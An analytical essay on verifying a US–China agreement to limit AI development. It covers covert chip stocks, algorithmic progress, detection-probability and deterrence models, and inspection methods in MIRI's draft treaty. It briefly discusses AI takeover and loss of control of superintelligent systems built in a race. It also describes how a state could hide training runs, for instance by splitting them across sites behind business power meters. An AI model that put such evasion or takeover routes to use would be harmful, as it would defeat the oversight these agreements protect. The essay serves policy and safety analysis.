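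This is the main reason the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the scenario's writing, reports the group's conclusion that China would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5% of its chips and used them as dangerously as it could. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems.

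A simple calculation shows how much this conclusion depends on the importance of compute. Suppose that the open developers, if nothing restrained them, would need one year to get from the best permitted models to a decisive system. Suppose also that research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *a*. A project with 1/R of the open developers' compute then needs R^*a* years. If *a* is 1, twice the chips means twice the speed. If *a* is 0.5, it takes four times the chips to double the speed, and if *a* is 0.3 it takes about ten times. With 100 million H100-equivalents in open research, the covert project would need:

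| Hidden H100-equivalents | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 years | 100 years | 16 years |
| 500,000 | 200 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million | 67 years | 8 years | 3.5 years |
| 2.8 million | 36 years | 6 years | 3 years |

The values of *a* are invented, and the right one is hard to know. It should be low if progress depends mostly on good ideas and skilled people, and high if it depends mostly on large experiments. For 500,000 chips, "north of a decade" is a reasonable reading of the middle column, but a larger stock and a lower *a* reduce the time to three or four years. A stock of 10,000 chips looks harmless in every column, at least if methods don't change.

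The hidden stock of chips would probably not grow much after both governments took control of new chips, but the open stock could. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data center capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that its own forecast implies growth of roughly 2.5-fold a year through 2027. After three years of 2.5-fold growth, a covert project that began with as many chips as a leading company would have about a sixteenth as many. This growth protects the honest side only if the agreement lets its developers use the new chips. If the agreement freezes everyone at a fixed level, even a covert project that progresses slowly will eventually pass that level.

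### Algorithms that need less compute

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to any limit based on chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a result that takes 500,000 chips today would take about 22,000 in three years and about 15 in ten years. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous system, an agreement between governments that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

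Small projects probably don't benefit this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the improvements behind the trend and found that most saved little compute in small models. The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its plan similarly estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and called the question an important crux.

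If this is right, it helps mainly against the smallest projects. Half a million H100-equivalents can do a training run ten times the 10^26 threshold, well within the range where methods that depend on scale work. A hidden project of that size would therefore get much of the benefit of new algorithms, while a laboratory with a few hundred chips might get little.

Another participant in that discussion expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware. The human brain gives this idea some support, since by one rough estimate it performs about 10^15 operations a second, close to the peak speed of a single H100. If so, a covert stock of 1.5 million chips could run more than a million systems with the computing power of a brain. But estimates of what a brain computes vary enormously, and knowing that an efficient algorithm exists does not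 help anyone find it.

One argument that the danger is small is that large jumps in capability at low compute have been rare. DeepSeek is the best-known apparent case, but it looks less surprising once its earlier experiments are counted. The transformer was a real jump, but Google published it in 2017, and its full value appeared only when developers built much larger models. A covert project would also be unlikely to make the next such discovery, since it could try far fewer ideas than developers working openly. The historical record suggests that a sudden breakthrough is improbable, but it doesn't rule one out, because it is short and comes from a period when human researchers did nearly all the work.

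*AI 2040* deals with the problem by slowing algorithmic progress and letting the number of chips grow, because ideas, unlike most chips, spread to hidden projects. Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI progress could accelerate, objects that this leaves a huge stock of chips that governments could quickly turn to an AI race if the agreement collapsed. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan would instead restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve at whatever pace the shortage allows, and guesses that this might gain 15 to 30 years. But hidden chips would then be a larger share of a smaller total, and they would become more useful every year as algorithms improved.

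### Leaks, automated research and a late start

A hidden project doesn't have to make its own discoveries if it can use other people's. *AI 2040* would make all AI research public so that each side can see what the other is doing, but any covert team could read the same papers. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's plan suggested making it a crime to share advanced results outside a circle of cleared researchers. The group replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It would also leave the two governments able to cheat, because both would still know the methods. If someone found an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret, restrained only by its own fear of losing control.

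A covert project could also take results through spying or imitation. In testimony to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Mahmood described how Chinese companies use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek and others of doing this on a large scale. Distillation can produce a model close to the frontier without the cost of the original research, so a covert project might match the best permitted models very cheaply. The project would have to do its own work to get past them, because it would have no stronger model to copy.

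AI systems might do much of the research in a covert project. Human researchers are hard to hide because they have colleagues and families, and some of them defect. Automating research would ease the project's staff shortage and make it easier to keep secret, since it would need fewer people. But these systems would run on chips that could otherwise be used for training, which would worsen the project's chip shortage.

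The date of the agreement may matter more than any of this. The AI Futures Project's scenario starts its agreement a year before AI can fully take over programming, and one of the project's researchers thinks that is a very good position. The researcher would worry much more about covert projects if the agreement began at the point of full takeover or later. The table above assumes that open developers would need a year to get from the permitted level to a decisive system. If the two sides stop when they are only three months away, every figure falls to a quarter. The covert project with 500,000 chips then needs 3.5 years in the middle column instead of 14, and the one with 2.8 million chips needs about nine months in the last column. Astral Codex Ten notes that coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, took over quickly in early 2026, so governments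 that want the safer starting point may not have long.

### What would make a lead decisive

A state that secretly trained the best model in the world would still have to turn it into power. People define a decisive advantage differently, and what a covert project would have to achieve depends on the definition.

One kind of decisive advantage is military. A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, so an attacker that could find and destroy nearly all of them would have a decisive advantage. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that American AI could help locate and destroy China's missiles. Besides the AI model, the attacker would need satellites and other sensors to supply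 the data, and weapons that could hit nearly all the targets at once. Analyzing data the military already collects might take little time, but building new sensors and missiles would take years and be hard to hide. The Chinese researchers' fear concerns American AI in general, most of which is not secret, so an agreement that only stopped covert runs would not remove it.

The AI Futures Project is more worried about exclusive control of superintelligence. *AI 2040* describes an outcome in which one person or a very small group controls the world's only superintelligent systems for some months, and those systems present options that amount to taking over the world. A lead of months could therefore be enough for a takeover. But the AI Futures Project also expects that humans would not keep control of superintelligent systems built in a race, and a rushed secret project seems unlikely to do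 better. This risk makes a covert project more dangerous to the world but less attractive to a state that believes the warning.

An advantage could also build up through economic growth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one growing at 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have grown about ninefold, and America could easily overpower China. But this kind of advantage can't stay secret, because the cheating state would have to use its AI throughout its economy, and the other side would see the growth long before the ten years were up.

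In all these cases, a state can run only as many copies of its secret model as its hidden chips allow, and once it moves the model onto declared chips, inspectors have a chance to notice. In the 2029 scenario, the hidden project has 500,000 chips and the rest of the world has about 400 times as many, all available to run models at the permitted level. The secret model would have to be good enough to make up for that difference. This is conceivable for a superintelligence, and for a few narrow tasks such as breaking into computer networks, but very unlikely for a model that is only slightly ahead.

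### One run or a long program

The worst-case standard is usually stated to cover *any* forbidden run. But a small run, such as one just over the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, could not credibly produce a decisive system with present methods. Only a drastic improvement in algorithms would change this, and it would affect every agreement. If a few hundred chips were enough to build a decisive system, inspectors could not find them all, and the worst-case standard would rule out any agreement.

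A run above a certain size is a more plausible threat, but the size depends on what the agreement permits. If both sides declare their runs but can build as much as they like, 500,000 hidden chips are unlikely to produce anything better than what the open developers have. Under a strict cap, the same chips could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in a year, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit. Even the 10,000 chips at the bottom of the MIRI author's range could exceed the limit more than a hundredfold. A large covert run is therefore the greatest threat to the proposals that would slow AI the most, which is a fair reason for their supporters to want stronger verification than others do. The draft treaty also restricts research into better methods, which would slow a cheating party somewhat.

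Even under a strict cap, one large training run would probably be only a first step. The cheating state would have a strong model that nobody else had, but it would still need to use the model for research, train successors, and find a way to turn the result into power before the other side noticed. A sustained program of this kind, with several hundred thousand chips or more, is the form of cheating that could most plausibly become decisive. Estimates of its length range from a few years to well over a decade if the agreement starts early, but may fall below a year if it starts late and the hidden stock of chips is large.

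Such a program gives verifiers more to find than a single run does. The chips need power and repairs throughout, and a growing number of people know about the program. Verifiers who accept this account could set the smallest violation they must be able to detect at, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. They would have to lower that figure as algorithms improved, and start with a much lower one if the agreement came late.

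## How the assumption sets the required chance of detection

The required chance of detection depends on how likely the rival is to attempt a violation and how much harm a missed one would do. A government that roughly estimates both can calculate the lowest chance of detection at which an agreement is still worth signing. If it assumes that any missed violation is fatal, that minimum rises toward 100%.

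### A break-even rule

Suppose that an agreement both sides keep is worth G to a government, compared with having no agreement. The rival starts a covert program with probability q, and the government loses L if nobody finds the program in time. Let d be the detection probability, and assume for simplicity that a program does no harm if someone finds it in time. The expected loss from undetected cheating is then q(1 − d)L. Signing is worthwhile if this is no greater than G, so detection must be at least:

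d = 1 − G/(qL)

If the result is zero or less, the agreement is worth signing even without verification. The table gives the required chance of detection for two sizes of loss, with G set at 1.

| Chance that the rival cheats (q) | Required detection if L = 100 | Required detection if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |

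With a loss of 100, the required chance of detection rises steeply at first and then levels off. It goes from zero to 90% as the chance of cheating rises from 1% to 10%, but only from 90% to 99% as the chance of cheating rises from 10% to 100%. Two governments can therefore agree about the stakes and still disagree about whether they need verification at all, if one thinks the rival has a 1% chance of cheating and the other thinks 10%.

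As L grows, G/(qL) shrinks toward zero, and the required chance of detection approaches 100% for any q above zero. A government that assumes an unlimited loss therefore needs certain detection even when the rival is very unlikely to cheat. Harsanyi objected to maximin because it disregards probability in this way. Since no inspection system is certain to detect cheating, such a government can't sign any agreement.

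However, this result holds only if G stays fixed while L grows, which makes sense only if the rival could not inflict the same loss without an agreement. If the rival would win an open race with probability r, avoiding that risk is part of the agreement's value, and the gain becomes G + rL. As L grows, the required detection then approaches 1 − r/q. A government that sees a 5% chance of losing the race (r) and a 10% chance of a covert program (q) needs no more than 50% detection, however large L is. If the two chances are equal, it needs none. Demanding certain detection makes sense only if a government believes it has little or no chance of losing a race.

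### Stating a tolerated risk

A usable standard must specify what chance of an undetected violation a government will accept. In the break-even rule, this chance is q(1 − d), which must not exceed G/L. With a loss of 100, the chance is 1% in every row of the table where the rule requires any detection. Proposals for AI agreements are often vaguer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for "early and reliable" warning, with violations "very likely to be detected", which could mean an 80% or a 99.9% chance of detection.

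Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence that a claim of compliance is true. This is different from a 90% chance of detecting a violation. If a government initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a covert program, and its monitoring would find 90% of such programs, it can be about 91% confident of compliance when the monitoring finds nothing. If it initially thinks the chance is only 10%, it is already 90% confident before any monitoring.

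According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers proposed its four numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. A first set of numbers for AI could also be provisional, since governments would need to revise it as they learned more.

Ruling out a risk entirely can take many times more inspections than reducing it to a very low level. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall 2026) considers a cheater in the United States who splits a run of 10^26 operations into groups of 16 chips and hides each group behind the electricity meter of a larger business. The run needs about 130 sites to finish within two years, and about 235,000 sites use enough power to conceal a group. Inspectors who chose sites at random would need about 2,650 visits a year to have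 a 95% chance of finding at least one group in that time. By the same arithmetic, a 99% chance takes about 4,100 visits a year and a 99.9% chance about 6,000. Certainty takes visits to nearly every site, or about 117,000 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that US workplace safety inspectors make.

Smaller violations are much harder to find this way. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, so a 95% chance of detecting it requires about 24,000 visits a year. These figures also assume trustworthy power-grid data and inspectors who never overlook a group of chips, so they overstate what one state could detect on a rival's territory.

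### Deterring a violation

The break-even rule treats q as fixed, but a rival that expects inspectors to catch it is less likely to cheat. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a branch of mathematics built on this idea. An inspector and a possible violator each choose a strategy, and the inspector looks for a scheme under which the violator does best by obeying the rules.

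Parshall takes a condition from Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*. A rational state cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty), where the gain is what it wins by escaping detection and the penalty is what it loses if caught. If the two are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it, but if the gain is nine times the penalty, it takes a 90% chance. Parshall points out that inspectors should therefore aim for a higher chance of detection when the cheater expects great benefits from a frontier model. A decisive advantage might be worth so much that deterrence, too, would require near-certain detection, unless the penalty were also very large.

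The penalty for cheating may include the danger of the race that follows. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model two rivals who abandon all restraint once one catches the other cheating. They score a working agreement at 1, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If winning the race is worth no more than 1.5 and the race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating has a lower expected value than complying as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning.

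Two further assumptions turn this into a detection probability: a cheat who escapes detection always wins, barring catastrophe, and one who is caught faces an even race. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of about 52%, or 89% if winning is worth 2. If the race has more than a one-in-three chance of catastrophe and winning is worth 1.5, even a state that is sure to win has no reason to cheat. A government that shares the most serious fears about AI is therefore easier to deter, but only if it also believes that its own covert program would be dangerous.

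### Deterrence and assurance in Gan's model

Deterring a violation may take much less monitoring than being confident of catching one. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on the difference. In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader, and either country may secretly resume work. Four terms matter here:

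- Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if one country were secretly advancing.
- The response window, w, is measured in months. For a cheating follower, Gan sets it at the time the follower needs to catch the paused leader, minus any delay in restarting the leader's program.
- A breakout is a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time.
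- The payoffs are what each outcome is worth to a country: 2.5 for an agreement that both keep, 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

Findings arrive at random at an average rate m, so the chance of at least one within a window of length w is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost to illustrate the method, so the results that follow are calculations from those inputs, not forecasts.

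At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months. A cheating country receives 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if the other side finds out and restarts the race. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating yields 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. Any higher chance makes cheating worse than keeping the agreement. A 32% chance over 12 months requires a detection rate of 0.0319 a month, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, most breakouts would succeed before anyone found them.

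Gan therefore gives a second formula for governments that want assurance. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below a tolerated level β, monitoring intensity must reach ln(1/β)/w. For 95% detection, β is 0.05 and the required intensity is about 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the intensity needed for deterrence.

Monitoring with a 95% chance of detection would cost each country in the example 6.7, more than four times the 1.5 it gains by keeping the agreement rather than racing, so neither would pay for it. Each unit of monitoring intensity costs 27, so each country would pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month, which gives a detection probability of about 49%. The 95% standard would become affordable only if the unit cost fell to about 6. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might expose, so the most monitoring that countries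 would accept could be lower.

The model gives good reason to think an agreement can work without near-certain detection, but this depends on knowing what the rival wants. The chance of detection needed for deterrence is one minus the ratio of the rival's gain from cooperating rather than racing to its gain from a successful breakout rather than racing. In the example, these gains are 1.5 and 2.2 for the follower, which values a breakout at 3.2. If it valued a breakout at 11, deterrence would take 85% detection. At any value above about 3.9, deterrence takes more detection than the two countries will pay for. Someone who believes a breakout brings a decisive advantage will probably think 3.2 is far too low.

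A government that is unsure of its rival's motives can combine deterrence with the break-even rule. If an undetected violation would do 100 times as much harm as the agreement does good, a 32% chance of detection is acceptable only if the chance that the rival cheats despite deterrence is below about 1.5%. With a 95% chance of detection, the government could accept a 20% chance of cheating. Deterrence might well bring the chance of cheating below 1.5% for a cautious and well-informed rival, but a leader who was desperate or underestimated the monitoring might cheat anyway.

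Deterrence also fails if the follower doubts that the leader would respond to a detected violation. Gan tested the model with a much higher estimate of the danger, an 80% chance that a race beginning at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, even after detecting a violation, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

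### How a shrinking window raises the requirement

In Gan's example, both countries stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause has more computing power than one that starts early, so it takes less time to catch up with the paused leader. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating stays at 32%, but inspectors have less time to achieve it and must work more intensively.

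The first three columns below come from Gan's results, with rounding, and the last two apply the same formulas.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month for 95% detection | Detection at the most the countries will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.42 | 33% |
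| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.52 | 27% |

After 18.9 months, even deterrence costs more than the countries will pay. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, this happens after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement never works at Gan's original monitoring cost.

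A longer window has the opposite effect. If a covert program needed five years to become decisive, as some estimates for an early agreement suggest, monitoring at 0.0319 findings a month would have an 85% chance of finding it in time. The most monitoring that Gan's countries would pay for would raise that chance to 96%. The required monitoring therefore depends as much on how long a covert program takes as on how bad a successful one would be.

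Gan's window may also be too short. Gan counts a follower as having won once it passes the paused leader. But in the same simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months, the leader still restarts on schedule and becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If "decisive" means building such AI first, the follower's breakout is not decisive. The window is right only if a temporary lead is enough, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

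### The least guarded route

A verification regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check, because a cheater can choose how to cheat. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that declared data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no large stocks of chips are hidden elsewhere. A violation needs to get past only one of these checks, so a rational cheater picks the one with the lowest chance of detection.

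Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations by each of the first three routes but only 40% of hidden stocks. The regime's detection probability is then 40%, and the break-even rule should use this lowest figure. Raising the figure for hidden stocks to 60% would raise the regime's probability to 60%, whereas raising the other three to 99.9% would leave it at 40%.

Baker and colleagues note two exceptions. The weakest route may be so expensive or slow that the cheater prefers a better-guarded one. A cheater could also combine small violations, using some hidden chips and some unaccounted time in declared data centers, which could make detection more or less likely. As a precaution, inspectors could look for violations half as large as the one they want to rule out.

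For AI, detection is probably weakest for hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how well different controls work as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Monitoring known data centers and tracking new chips from the factory both remain workable, because inspectors can follow each chip. Searching for hidden chips gets harder, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

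They also found that existing proposals pay more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. Using public sources, researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. That search covered only large sites, so official inspectors with wider powers should do better. The older IAEA system had the same weakness. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues trace the IAEA's wider focus on undeclared sites to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program.

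### When several methods add up

Several imperfect methods can together make detection very likely if they watch the same route and fail for different reasons. A cheater then has to escape all of them, and the probability of doing so is the product of the probabilities of escaping each one. If six independent methods each detect 40% of violations, a cheater escapes with probability 0.6^6, or about 5%, so the probability of detection is about 95%.

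Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of this kind. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is supposed to cover all four verification tasks, so that adding one strengthens every route, including the weakest. Baker and colleagues describe the six as "largely independent", but warn that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

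A covert program built with chips that went missing before the agreement would be hard to detect. Inspectors could not attach devices to chips they had never found, and older chips might lack the necessary security features. If that left only the three layers that depend on people, each with a 40% chance of detecting the program, the combined chance of detection would fall to 78%.

Even 78% may be too high, because those three methods could easily fail together. A small, loyal and isolated team would produce few whistleblowers, reveal little in interviews and be hard for spies to infiltrate. If there is a 30% chance that a rival can assemble a team that defeats all three, adding more methods like them cannot raise the chance of detection above 70%.

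A signal also has to be clear enough to act on. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenders can keep adding methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk, since random checks need to catch only one instance. But it warns that deterrence weakens if the cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, and that responding to every anomaly would mean acting on false alarms. Combining different kinds of evidence helps with both problems. For example, sales records that show a gap in a country's chip inventory could back up an ambiguous intelligence report, and the gap would remain even if everyone on a secret team stayed loyal.

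## The access that inspectors would need

To reach a given chance of detection, inspectors need access to records, buildings and computers, and the strictest proposals also require access to people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes methods that a state can use alone, methods that need the host's permission, and methods that need new or modified hardware. Satellites place almost no burden on the country they observe, while inspections of factories and data centers burden companies, and the most intrusive measures burden individual scientists.

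MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 includes all of these. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, limit further training of existing models to 10^23, put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under inspection, and restrict research. Scher and colleagues defend the search for small clusters by arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

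The AI Futures Project's plan lets the monitored stock of computing power keep growing, so a small hidden stock matters less each year. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, argues that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Inspectors under this plan would therefore need much less access than inspectors under MIRI's plan.

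### What outsiders can see

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on data centers, because building permits and company announcements are not reliable enough on their own. The images show that a large site exists and roughly how big it is, but not what its chips are computing.

They also become unreliable for sites that use less than about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this mainly to cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat. Its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs the kind of cooling plant normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same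 cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 has no distinctive exterior features.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide facilities, they think outsiders cannot rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

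Electricity records can reveal a data center by its high, steady demand. But cryptocurrency mines, large refrigerators and some factories have similar demand, and the number of possible sites rises quickly as the load shrinks. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is also ordinary for a mid-size business, of which there are millions. Utilities hold the records, so inspectors need the host's cooperation and have to trust that the figures are genuine.

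The table shows what this means for MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, using the chip speed assumed earlier.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Visible from outside | Monitored under MIRI's timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Size, power lines, cooling | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Unusually large cooling plant | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | Little | Day 10 |
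| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | Nothing distinctive | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | Nothing distinctive | Second year |

The access that inspectors need depends heavily on where the parties set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with explicit bans. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations, *Building the Pause Button* would set the limit at 10^25, and MIRI would set it at 10^24. A cheater willing to take a year would need about 79,000 H100s to reach the highest limit, 800 to reach the middle one and 80 to reach MIRI's. Satellites have a good chance of finding a site with 79,000 H100s, but almost no chance of finding one with 800 or 80.

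### Sales records and chip factories

Sales records show inspectors who bought a chip, but not which building it is in. They work better than satellites for finding small stocks. Public researchers have identified the owners of most leading AI chips, but not the buildings that house them. Of the 4.5 million chips they had not traced to a particular company, about 1.1 million were somewhere in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

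Under the MIRI draft, chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers would hand over several years of records, and foreign inspectors could check samples of them. The AI Futures Project's proposal would also require buyers to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling. The burden is a loss of commercial secrecy, since the records show who is buying how much from whom.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the American think tank IAPS, treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. Sales records do not show where a chip is now or how it is being used. They help mainly to identify its user, and they become less reliable each time the chip changes hands.

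Counting chips as factories make them would at least stop the unexplained stock from growing. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory, through testing and assembly, to its installation in a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could together cap the world's annual output. The draft leaves the methods, such as cameras and counts at each stage, to a later annex.

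Monitoring chip factories is easier than it sounds because there are few of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect factory controls to remain effective longer than searches for hidden chips. A secret factory might become feasible if simpler chips were enough to violate an agreement, but it would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

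Much of this burden would fall on places outside the rivalry, above all Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. China's growing chip industry would need the same monitoring. Even accurate counts would miss chips that left the factory before counting began.

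### Inside declared data centers

The MIRI draft gives each government 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices). The government must then register the chips by serial number and make sure they are in monitored facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are. A university or small company might have to move its chips elsewhere and use them remotely, although it would still own them. Anyone who wanted to move chips later would have to give two weeks' notice, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

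The 120-day deadline looks too optimistic. According to the draft's appendix, inspectors would reach clusters of 100 by day 100 but would not reach clusters of 16 until the second year.

Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these sites, with help from cameras and sensors that measure power and network traffic. A permanent presence has precedents, such as the two resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial nuclear plant. An inspector who walks through a data center can count the chips and see whether they are switched on, but cannot tell whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

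The MIRI draft would require advance approval for any training run above 10^22 operations. The developer would have to report its training code and data, let officials examine them, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. At the speed used in the table, 16 H100s would reach that threshold in 18 days, so the rule would cover a great deal of ordinary academic and commercial work.

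A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions mostly sends and receives text. The AI Futures Project would remove the fast network that links racks of chips, which would make training much slower but leave enough capacity for answering questions. This method doesn't require anyone to read the developer's code. It would work less well if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is partly why the MIRI draft bans research into such methods.

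Inspectors could also check a sample of the work afterward. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes devices that tap the cables between servers and produce a digital fingerprint of everything that passes through. The owner keeps the data itself. Inspectors pick records at random, and a sealed system reruns the computations to check whether the results match the fingerprints.

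Random sampling reduces how much inspectors have to rerun. If they rerun one record in every thousand, the chance that they miss all of 3,000 forbidden computations is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A large training run involves far more computations than that. But the method works only if the taps record everything, so people still have to guard the cables and the building.

Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether an existing model is helping with forbidden research, because they need to know what people are asking it to do. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption is much less safe after the rapid spread of coding agents in 2026. Checking how people use a model also exposes customers' data and developers' methods, unless the inspectors' equipment can detect forbidden research without revealing that information.

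### Short-notice visits

None of these measures covers undeclared buildings. The MIRI draft addresses these with "challenge inspections", which require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles as they left. Inspectors can determine whether a building contains a large number of chips by visiting it, but they first need to know which building to visit.

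The draft allows at most 20 such visits a year in each country. That may be enough to follow up good intelligence but is far too few for a random search. In Parshall's example of a run split among 130 American sites, 20 random visits a year would have about a 2% chance of finding any of the sites before the run finished. The worst-case standard would therefore depend on spies, whistleblowers and records to identify the right building.

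The draft is the fullest strict proposal now available, but it also contains a large loophole. A challenge inspection needs unanimous approval from the draft's executive council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious and might lead the other side to retaliate, but neither country would have an enforceable right to enter a suspicious building in the other's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure, is stricter because its council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

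Military sites are the hardest case because they are natural places for a covert run and hold many secrets unrelated to AI. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive data centers. Scher and colleagues accept that this might look unfair to owners of other data centers. Access would also be weakest at the sites a suspicious government would most want to inspect.

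### Auditors and researchers

The draft would put American and Chinese auditors inside selected organizations, including companies that used to do AI research and projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden work. An auditor who spends months in an office can learn what the staff are doing, which a power meter cannot show. But the auditor cannot see what a former employee is doing in another city, and the company has to work with an official of a rival government in the building.

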